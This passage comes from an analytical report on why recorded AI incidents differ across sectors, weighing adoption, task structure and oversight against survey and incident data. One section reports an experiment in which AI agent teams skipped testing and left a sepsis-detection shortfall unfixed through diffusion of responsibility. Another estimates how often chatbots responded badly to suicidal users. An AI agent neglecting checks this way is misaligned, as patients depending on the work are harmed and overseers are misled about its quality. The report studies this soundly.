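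The apparent growth is uncertain too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use in finance and insurance at 33.9% in early May and found no significant change since December.

The bureau has also changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. With the new wording, manufacturing's rate jumped by 7.5 points to about two and a half times its old level, though factories' use of AI had presumably not changed much in those weeks. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Healthcare's rate dropped from 27.6% to 24.6% in the next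 survey. The new wording may have confused some respondents, or the drop may be noise.

Surveys outside the United States confirm that AI is widely used, but they don't settle which sectors use it most. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. The American figure was 78%, more than four times the Census Bureau's rate at about the same time. Allen thinks firm size probably explains a considerable share of the difference. The American part of the executive survey gives more weight to large employers, which use AI more, while the Census Bureau counts every firm equally.

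### Why the share of firms is a poor measure of exposure

The Census rate measures only whether firms used AI at all in a two-week period, not how many documents they drafted or claims they decided with it. A law firm that asked a chatbot for one advertising slogan counts the same as one that drafts every brief with AI.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common was sales and marketing, where AI is unlikely to produce a false court citation or a wrong diagnosis. Executives may not use AI much themselves. Those in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours a week, according to Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*.

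Counting firms also gives too little weight to large employers. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the adoption rate rose from 18% to 32%. The survey's response rate was around 10%, and firms that answered may use AI more or less than firms that didn't, which weighting by employment doesn't correct.

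Employees may use AI even if their firm hasn't adopted it. In March 2026, about 55% of American workers reported using AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). Only about 20% of firms reported using it that spring. Firm size again explains some of this gap, but employees who use chatbots without telling anyone also add to exposure.

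The gap between sectors depends on whether adoption is measured by share of firms or share of workers. Allen reports that generative AI use among manufacturing workers grew by 14.5 points, or 58%, in a year, which implies that about 40% of them used it by November 2025. Manufacturing's adoption rate was therefore nearly two-thirds of that in professional services when measured by share of workers, compared with only about a third when measured by share of firms.

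Some of the people who cause or suffer recorded harms don't work in the sector, so its adoption rate doesn't count their use of AI. Most American court decisions on invented citations involve people representing themselves. In healthcare, patients ask chatbots about their symptoms, and in finance, criminals use deepfakes to sell fake investments. Exposure in these areas could double without any change in the Census adoption figures.

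### Comparing the ranks

The table ranks the sectors by adoption and by two counts of incidents. The older count, from CSET, uses nearly the same broad categories as the Census figures.

| Sector | Adoption rank | Rank by AIID additions, May–July 2026 | Rank by CSET's count (four categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 1 | 1 (12 incidents) | 2 (8) |
| Finance | 2= | 3 (1) | 3 (7, shared with insurance) |
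| Insurance | 2= | 4= (0) | 3 (7, shared with finance) |
| Healthcare | 4 | 2 (2) | 1 (15) |
| Manufacturing | 5 | 4= (0) | 4 (3) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. The correlation between adoption and the newer count is 0.55. With the sectors merged into four categories, the correlation between adoption and CSET's count is 0.40. Both are positive, as the adoption explanation predicts.

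Neither figure is good evidence for the explanation, because five sectors are too few. Five sectors without ties can be ranked in 120 orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect match or an exact reversal 1.7% of the time (2 in 120). If one pair of neighbours in a perfect match swaps places, the correlation is still 0.9, but chance would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, 8.3% of the time. Only a perfect match or an exact reversal would therefore be significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

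The result is far from significant at the 5% level. Allowing for ties, randomly shuffling the newer incident counts would produce a correlation of at least 0.55 in either direction 40% of the time. With CSET's four categories, even a perfect match would not have reached the 5% level. The same problem applies to any other explanation tested by ranking these five sectors.

The size of the gaps is more informative than the ranks. Professional services firms are only about 4% more likely to use AI than finance firms, but legal work has twelve times as many recent incidents as finance. If harms occurred and were recorded at the same rates in both sectors, law would need twelve times finance's exposure to AI. That seems very unlikely, since law is only one part of professional services.

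Adding investment scams and similar frauds would bring finance close to law, but criminals used the AI in those cases, so the adoption rate of banks and brokers wouldn't explain them.

### Incidents and usage over time

Comparing AI incidents with AI usage from year to year avoids some of the problems of comparing sectors as different as law firms and factories. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and another of usage for generative and other frontier AI, covering 2023 to 2025. They divided each data series by its own 2023 value where they had one, then averaged the results.

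The incident index has four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AIID
- OpenAI's figures for content notices, moderation actions and reports of child exploitation material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child exploitation material
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, from a George Washington University database (173 after removing duplicates and irrelevant cases)

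The usage index has five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on access to models. Trout and colleagues gave business spending double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumer use.

| | 2025 value (2023 = 1) | Range after dropping any one series |
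|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | 2.54–5.94 |
| Usage index | 19.26 | 15.13–33.58 |
| Incidents ÷ usage | 0.196 | 0.112–0.309 |

Usage grew about five times as much as incidents, so recorded incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues also dropped two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. In the exception, which left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, the incident index rose to 145.8, mainly because the remaining company figures had very little data for 2023.

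These tests show that the fall doesn't depend on one odd series. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't establish whether the indices measure the right things. They have only three annual data points. Their incident index combines actual harms with misuse that companies blocked and allegations that courts haven't decided. A company that invests more in detection will also report more violations. On the usage side, newer models often process much more text to answer the same question, and Google's figures include AI that runs automatically in its search engine.

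The ratio also can't distinguish safer AI from poorer recording, because recorded incidents divided by usage equals the harm rate multiplied by the recording rate (the share of harms that get recorded). If the harm rate had stayed constant, the recording rate would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level to produce this ratio. Such a fall is somewhat plausible, because one editor is responsible for about six in ten of the AIID's incidents, and no editor could handle nineteen times as many in two years. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

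The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the 91% fall over two years in AIID incidents per dollar of business spending. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. The moderation figures may have risen partly because OpenAI got better at finding violations, so the true improvement could be between these two percentages or outside that range.

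Some counts of recorded harms have grown much faster than AI adoption. The number of American court decisions about invented citations rose fourteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services grew by 68%, and the share of workers using generative AI grew by 31%. Lawyers and litigants may have used AI much more intensively than these figures reflect, but judges and researchers had also started looking for the problem.

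### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate exposure and harm directly for one kind of incident. They asked how many American conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. No company publishes that number for all chatbots, so they built it up from partial data:

1. **Users.** They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, kept the 18% in the United States, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to cover rival chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
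2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every month and every chatbot gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harmful conversations.** From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

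The share of relevant conversations that were harmful therefore fell from 60% (2.4 ÷ 4) to 33% (4 ÷ 12), about 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper prints this step as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which is garbled, but the totals support the conclusion. The number of harmful conversations rose because relevant conversations tripled, even though a smaller share of them were harmful.

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and have medium confidence in it. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then ran random simulations within those margins. The simulations gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating, meaning that harm per conversation had risen. They therefore think improvement is modestly more likely than not.

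Even that may be generous. The method applies the same 0.15% to every user, so relevant conversations tripled only because the estimated number of users did. The fall in harm per conversation comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. Other chatbots may have improved less, and their share of users was growing. Many of the 4 million conversations are also strictly hazards, because a bad response may not injure anyone.

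Annual totals also hide a sharp change within 2025. The same inputs give an estimate of about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). If the inputs are right, the weekly number ended roughly where it began, despite seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

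Matching entries in the AIID rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and those in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77. Both counts grew much faster than the estimated number of relevant conversations, whereas incidents in Trout and colleagues' index grew much more slowly than usage. Lawsuits and publicity about chatbots and suicide probably increased the share of incidents that were recorded. The OECD's matches include only one separate case for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show a trend.

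### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much better measure of exposure, because companies can count the miles the cars drive. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year, and penalizes those that don't. Researchers can therefore check an incident database against records that don't depend on journalists.

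Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the California records to test a method borrowed from disease surveillance. Their model adjusts incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. It then assigns each month to one of six phases:

1. no known incidents
2. rare incidents
3. rapid expansion, with incidents growing faster than use
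4. a persistently high rate without effective controls
5. a persistent but lower rate, with controls that visibly help
6. rare incidents, with effective controls

The AIID was a very poor guide to the collision reports. It recorded at most four driverless car incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, rising to 0.20 after allowing for late press coverage. When Abraham and colleagues divided each series into phases separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

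This result casts doubt on the adoption explanation as well as the database. If press-based counts can't track collisions within one industry in one state, they are unlikely to track exposure across industries as different as law and manufacturing. The comparison is imperfect, however, because journalists reasonably ignore many minor collisions that companies must report.

Abraham and colleagues then divided incidents by miles driven, using data from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was nearly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. But the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are compatible with no change. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the incident count. That inference fits poorly with a flat count, because if companies drove more miles without more recorded incidents,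 the count wasn't following miles driven either.

The incidents in this calculation also come from press reports, so the rate per mile could be lower because the cars are safer or because journalists cover a smaller share of incidents. Dividing the number of compulsory collision reports by miles driven would avoid most of this problem.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts should combine the model's output with their knowledge of an industry rather than rely on it alone. By reading AIID reports, they could identify Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's 2023 withdrawal. These events mark changes in how much companies were driving, which the monthly counts had not shown.

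Abraham and colleagues also applied the method to deepfakes, for which nobody counts exposure. They substituted the number of people who had starred (bookmarked) popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. Someone who stars a tool and never uses it therefore counts the same as someone who makes a thousand fake videos. They accept that the results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not harm per use.

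None of the five sectors publishes a measure of AI use as good as miles driven. Medicare Advantage insurers come closest with their counts of the requests they decide, but those counts don't show which decisions involved an algorithm.

### How much adoption explains

Adoption must matter to some extent, because nobody could file a citation invented by a chatbot before people used chatbots. It may also explain part of manufacturing's low count. In the winter survey, professional services firms were about 2.8 times as likely as manufacturers to use AI. CSET assigned eight incidents to professional services and three to manufacturing, a ratio of 2.7. The two ratios are probably close by coincidence, because the incident counts are small and the sectors differ in size.

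Recorded incidents do not follow adoption in healthcare. Finance and insurance firms were about 1.4 times as likely as healthcare firms to use AI, but they had about half as many CSET incidents (7 compared with 15). The mismatch is much larger for law and finance in the newer count.

Differences in adoption could plausibly explain why one of these sectors has two or three times as many recorded harms as another, but not why one has twelve times as many as a sector that uses AI at nearly the same rate. Most of that twelvefold gap must come from uses of AI that business surveys miss, or from differences in how often AI causes harm or how often anyone records it.

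## Do recorded harms follow the structure of the task?

Differences in AI adoption don't explain most of the twelvefold gap between recorded incidents in law and finance. Differences between the tasks might explain more of it, either because AI does harm more often in some tasks or because people notice the harm more often. For example, an AI system that drafts court filings and one that scores loan applications could go wrong equally often and still have very different incident records, because anyone can look up a cited case but a refused applicant can't inspect the lender's model.

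### Five features of a task

- **Cheap outside checks.** Someone outside the organisation can tell quickly whether the output is right. This raises the recording rate. It can also lower the harm rate, because the user could run the same check, but only if the user bothers.
- **Reversibility.** Someone can undo the action before it does lasting damage. This lowers the harm rate. It probably lowers the recording rate too, since a quietly corrected mistake rarely interests a court or a journalist.
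- **An identifiable victim.** A particular person can show that the error hurt them. This mainly affects the recording rate, because complaints and lawsuits need a complainant.
- **Acting rather than advising.** A person can reject bad advice, so a system that only advises should have a lower harm rate. How much lower depends on how often people catch its errors. Advice also tends to lower the recording rate, because the person who followed it often gets the blame.
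- **Repetition.** One fault affects many cases. Each fault then does more harm, though the average harm per use needn't change. Repetition also lowers the recording rate if a database gives the whole fault a single entry.

A repeated fault can also be invisible to everyone it affects. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment with more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached cautions to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but among all patients offered it, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

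These changes may have helped patients, because doctors often overprescribe some of the drugs involved. But if the changes had been harmful, no single patient could have proved it, because the shift appears only when someone compares thousands of visits with and without the chatbot.

### Scoring the five cases

The table scores the best-documented case in each sector, which may not be typical of the sector.

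| Case | Cheap outside checks | Reversible | Identifiable victim | System acts | One fault repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations (law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Surgical navigation (healthcare) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| nH Predict (insurance) | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Earnest's lending models (finance) | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factory robots (manufacturing) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |

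Several of these scores are debatable:

- Invented citations repeat only in a loose sense. The same model invents different cases for different users, so finding one fake doesn't expose the others.
- A patient who wins an appeal can get the money back, but not the weeks of therapy missed while waiting. Similarly, a refused borrower can apply elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms or too late to enrol.
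- nH Predict gets "partly" for acting because the two sides dispute how much its estimates influenced physicians.
- Earnest's applicants knew that the company had refused them, but they couldn't tell whether the school variable was the reason. The alleged discrimination was visible only in statistics about groups.
- Anyone can see that a robot has hit a worker. Finding out whether learned software caused the movement requires the robot's logs.

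Legal work is the only case in which outside checks are clearly easy, and it also has the largest number of recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Factory robots rank next for ease of outside checks but have no recent entries. This weakens the explanation less than it seems to, because most officially recorded robot accidents don't appear to involve AI.

### Contrasts within a sector

Comparing two tasks in the same sector gives better evidence than comparing sectors such as law and manufacturing, because the profession and often the regulator stay the same.

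Lawyers use AI for both court filings and contracts, but invented citations dominate the public record and errors in contracts hardly appear in it. One explanation is that court files are public, though uncontested debt cases suggest that publicity alone isn't enough to expose errors. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, meaning that the creditor wins without opposition. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted one and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

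The Los Angeles court's staff review as many as 30,000 such requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. At a 4% rate, about 1,200 judgments a year would be wrong, with all the evidence in public files. Worledge and colleagues don't attribute these errors to AI, but their audit suggests that invented citations are discovered largely because an opponent has a reason to look. A second lawyer may check a contract too, but no judge then publishes the mistake. None of this shows whether AI makes more errors in filings or in contracts, so the contrast supports only an effect on how often errors are recorded.

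Some errors in the same filing are also harder to check than others. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools, it found all of the non-existent cases and 97% of the references that pointed to a different case, but only 83% of the misquotations and 18% of the wrong page references. Free databases often lack the official page numbers.

Some weaknesses are even harder to demonstrate. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of filings in which the citations are real but the reasoning lacks substance. A judge may suspect that AI wrote such an argument but cannot prove it by checking the citations.

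In healthcare, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving the TruDi surgical navigation system since it gained AI, and these describe injuries to at least ten people. AI note-taking tools have almost no public record of injuries, even though ECRI's survey respondents encountered them more than any other AI tool. This difference fits task structure well, because an injury during surgery has an obvious victim, date and place, whereas a wrong dose in a patient's notes may not cause harm until months later. But device makers must report injuries and suppliers of note-taking software usually don't have to, so reporting rules could also explain the difference, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

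The theory fits finance less well. Customers can often spot a wrong figure in an email from their bank, but they can't check a credit model, so customer service should produce more recorded incidents than lending. But the databases contain few incidents from either use, and the best-documented case, Earnest, is about lending. Perhaps customer service errors are too small or too easy to correct for anyone outside the bank to care. If so, an error must be both easy to check and harmful enough for outsiders to care about before it is recorded. The Earnest case became public through a state attorney general, who could demand records that applicants couldn't see.

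### How often people catch AI errors

Classifying surgical navigation and legal drafting as "advice" assumes that a person might stop a bad output. Experiments on automation bias measure how often people do so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's data labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. A task that takes a lot of work to check can therefore have a higher harm rate, because users miss more errors, and a lower recording rate, because outsiders miss them too.

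Most of the recent experiments with professionals involve doctors:

- *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to see ChatGPT-4o's advice either unaltered or with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically.
- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly gave 101 American radiologists no advice or one of three formats of GPT-4 advice on 20 cases.
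- Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 consultations with simulated patients, with an AI assistant visible in a random selection of them.
- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. There was no randomised control group.

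| Experiment | Result when the AI was wrong | Effect on accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias* trial | Physicians scored 73.3% with errors in half the cases, against 84.9% with unaltered advice | No group worked without AI |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 25–31% of the time after a plain answer, 30% after step-by-step reasoning and 63–80% after a ranked list | Up 12.2 points with step-by-step reasoning; no clear change with the other formats |
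| Cusacovich and colleagues | Doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 56% of the time when they could see it and 39% when they couldn't | Up 12.3 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers | Up 11.8 points |

Doctors often gave the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it (the 39%), presumably because difficult cases mislead people and software in similar ways. Only the excess over 39% could be due to the AI's influence, and Cusacovich and colleagues found that this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). The percentages from Spitzer and colleagues don't exclude such coincidences, and they are based on very few cases, because the AI got only four to seven of the 20 wrong, depending on the format.

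The *Automation Bias* trial avoids this problem because it planted the errors at random. After adjustment, the physicians who saw flawed advice scored 14 points lower. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Citations made doctors more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when doctors were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer. If they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't control which sources looked convincing, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. The result still casts doubt on the idea that citations make an AI's output safe to check quickly.

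Most real tools give wrong advice much less often than a trial with errors in half the cases, but people may be less vigilant when errors are rare. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults a diagram-drawing tool that failed one, three or five times in ten. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. Users of a better tool may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors.

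Other studies found less over-reliance. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial with pathologists, accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, compared with 3.1% (23 of 736 decisions) in the study by Chanda and colleagues. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which doctors who had an AI's assessment wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial doesn't isolate the cases where the AI was wrong.

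The type of user probably matters too. In a small pilot study, mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts this result with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI when classifying images.

Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, half of it wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer that three other AI models produced. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

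Experiments with law students have focused on the quality and speed of their work. Worledge and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 66 students reviewing default judgments. An AI assistant that linked each recommendation to quotations in the case file made them 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) found that a tool that retrieved legal sources improved students' work without adding hallucinations. In a third trial, with about 100 students, AI revision improved many weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. None of these headline results measures how often students accept a planted error, which the *Automation Bias* trial measured in doctors.

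The evidence on data analysts is observational. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes 22 professionals checking analyses done by AI. They first looked at what the tool had done, and didn't ask whether the result made sense until something seemed wrong. An error that looks normal could pass this kind of check.

Having a human in the loop thus seems to lower the harm rate, but the effect varies greatly with the task and the interface, so the "advice" column of the scoring table is a weak predictor.

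### When the checkers are also AI

Companies increasingly have AI agents check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is as safe as giving the whole job to one agent. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

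Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and to meet the detection goal the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445, which is over the cost goal. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

A team of AI agents, made up of one manager and eight programmers, usually caught fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. The team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't consistently have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

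Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

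Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and having the manager write a shared safety document. The experiments used only Claude models and deliberately conflicting goals, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. They do suggest that the number of reviewers is a poor measure of how well a company has checked its AI.

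### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sociologists have argued about task structure and accidents since long before language models existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow claimed that some technologies will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Small failures are inevitable in any large system.
2. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't understand at the time.
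3. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, so the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.
4. Extra safety devices add more parts that can interact, so they can't remove the danger and may increase it.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The group called these high-reliability organisations and credited their safety record to constant training, backup checks and close attention to small failures. Perrow's supporters can answer that the group chose organisations that had succeeded, and that a long run without a disaster may be partly luck.

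Knight Capital's trading loss fits Perrow's theory very well. Old code, a reused switch and one forgotten server were each harmless alone, but together they caused the loss, and the staff's attempted repair made it worse. But the reliability researchers could point to the 97 warning emails that nobody acted on. A firm that took small failures seriously might have prevented the loss without changing the technology.

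The other cases fit less well. A robot cell is tightly coupled, but a machine hitting a person who is standing in its path is easy to understand. Invented citations fit even less well, because weeks can pass between a filing and a ruling, and a single search would catch the mistake. Yet they are the most common of the five harms on record. Perrow was explaining rare disasters, while most recorded AI incidents are simple errors that somebody had time to catch. The allegation about nH Predict and Earnest's models is largely that they did what their owners wanted, and neither theory covers that.

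The teams of AI agents are more relevant to the dispute. Adding reviewers didn't reliably make the teams safer, which supports Perrow's doubts about adding safeguards. But changing how the teams were organised did make them safer, as the Berkeley group would expect.

### Features chosen after the fact

The main objection to all this is that anyone who already knows which sectors have many incidents can find features that match. The scoring table has five features and five cases, which is enough freedom to fit anything. To see this, count "yes" as 1, "partly" as ½ and "no" as 0, and let each case stand for its sector. The following formula then reproduces the AI Incident Database's additions for May to July 2026 exactly (12 for law, 2 for healthcare, 1 for finance and 0 for the other two):

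**incidents = 12.8 × cheap checks − 0.4 × reversible − 2.8 × identifiable victim − 3.6 × acts + 4.8 × repeats**

The formula's perfect fit is not evidence for the theory, because different weights would fit perfectly too if manufacturing had 12 incidents and law had none. The formula also implies that having an identifiable victim makes an incident less likely to appear, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

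In a fair test, the scores would come from people who haven't seen the incident counts. Two such researchers could score 40 uses of AI outside these five sectors, publish the scores, and predict that uses that outsiders can easily check would have more recorded incidents per hour of use. With 40 uses, a rank correlation of about 0.31 would be statistically significant, whereas with five sectors only a perfect correlation would be. Measuring the hours of use would be the hard part.

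Court filings allow a test that doesn't need those hours. Judges and opponents can already look up whether a case exists, but they need the full text to find a misquotation. If a court system made all its opinions free to read, recorded misquotations and misrepresented rulings should rise relative to invented cases, because only those errors would become much easier to check. If the mix of recorded errors stayed the same, ease of checking would matter less than the legal cases suggest.

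## Do recorded harms follow oversight?

An error that is easy to check may still go unrecorded if nobody outside the organisation has the job of checking. Oversight intensity is the third explanation for the uneven record, but incident counts are a poor test of it because oversight affects them in two opposite ways. Inspectors who can punish a firm give it a reason to prevent harm, which lowers the harm rate. They also find harms that nobody else would have recorded, which raises the recording rate.

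### A safer sector with more incidents

In this invented example, two sectors use AI equally often, but only one has regular inspections.

| | Inspected sector | Neglected sector |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harms | 100 | 500 |
| Recording rate | 60% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 10 |

The inspected sector has a fifth as many harms as the neglected one but six times as many recorded incidents. If a government starts inspecting the neglected sector, and this halves its harms to 250 but raises its recording rate to 10%, its recorded incidents will rise from 10 to 25, making the policy look like a failure.

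If oversight multiplies the harm rate by *h* and the recording rate by *m*, it multiplies the count by *h × m*. The recording rate can't exceed 100%, so *m* can't exceed 1.67 in the inspected sector, and cutting harms there by more than a further 40% must lower the count. In the neglected sector, *m* could be as high as 50, so only a cut of more than 98% would guarantee a lower count. New oversight is therefore most likely to raise the count where recording was worst.

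Among the five sectors, the strength of oversight seems to matter less than whether the overseers publish what they find.

| Sector | Main outside checkers | Do they publish individual cases? | AI Incident Database additions, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services (litigation) | Opponents and judges | Often | 12 |
| Healthcare (devices) | The FDA | Yes | 2 |
| Finance | Bank examiners | Rarely | 1 |
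| Insurance | State and federal regulators | Rarely | 0 |
| Manufacturing | Workplace safety inspectors | Yes, for severe injuries | 0 |

Banks and courts both check work closely, but bank examiners keep their findings confidential while judges publish theirs. Publication doesn't fully explain which harms get recorded, though. The FDA publishes far more device reports than reach the AIID, and most factory robot injuries don't appear to involve AI. This explanation was also chosen after the fact, as were the scores for task structure.

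### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks but have no general duty to report AI incidents to them. Their filings therefore give some idea of how much companies disclose about AI when they have to report only what is financially important.

Listed companies disclose very little about actual AI incidents in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident. Only four incidents were identifiable in the filings. For another three, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the event. In 278 cases the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and in 22 they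 contained nothing related.

The few substantive disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless car unit, Cruise. Severe incidents weren't clearly more likely to be disclosed than limited ones (2 of 42, compared with 4 of 215), but seven disclosures are too few to test this properly.

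All 307 incidents were already public, so this measures how often companies report known incidents to investors, not the share of AI harms that go unrecorded. The sample is also weak evidence about the five sectors, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the incidents.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked the easier question of whether companies had disclosed the general type of risk involved. They combined the three main incident databases, removed duplicates and found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident. They then used language models to sort the incidents and the risk warnings into 24 types.

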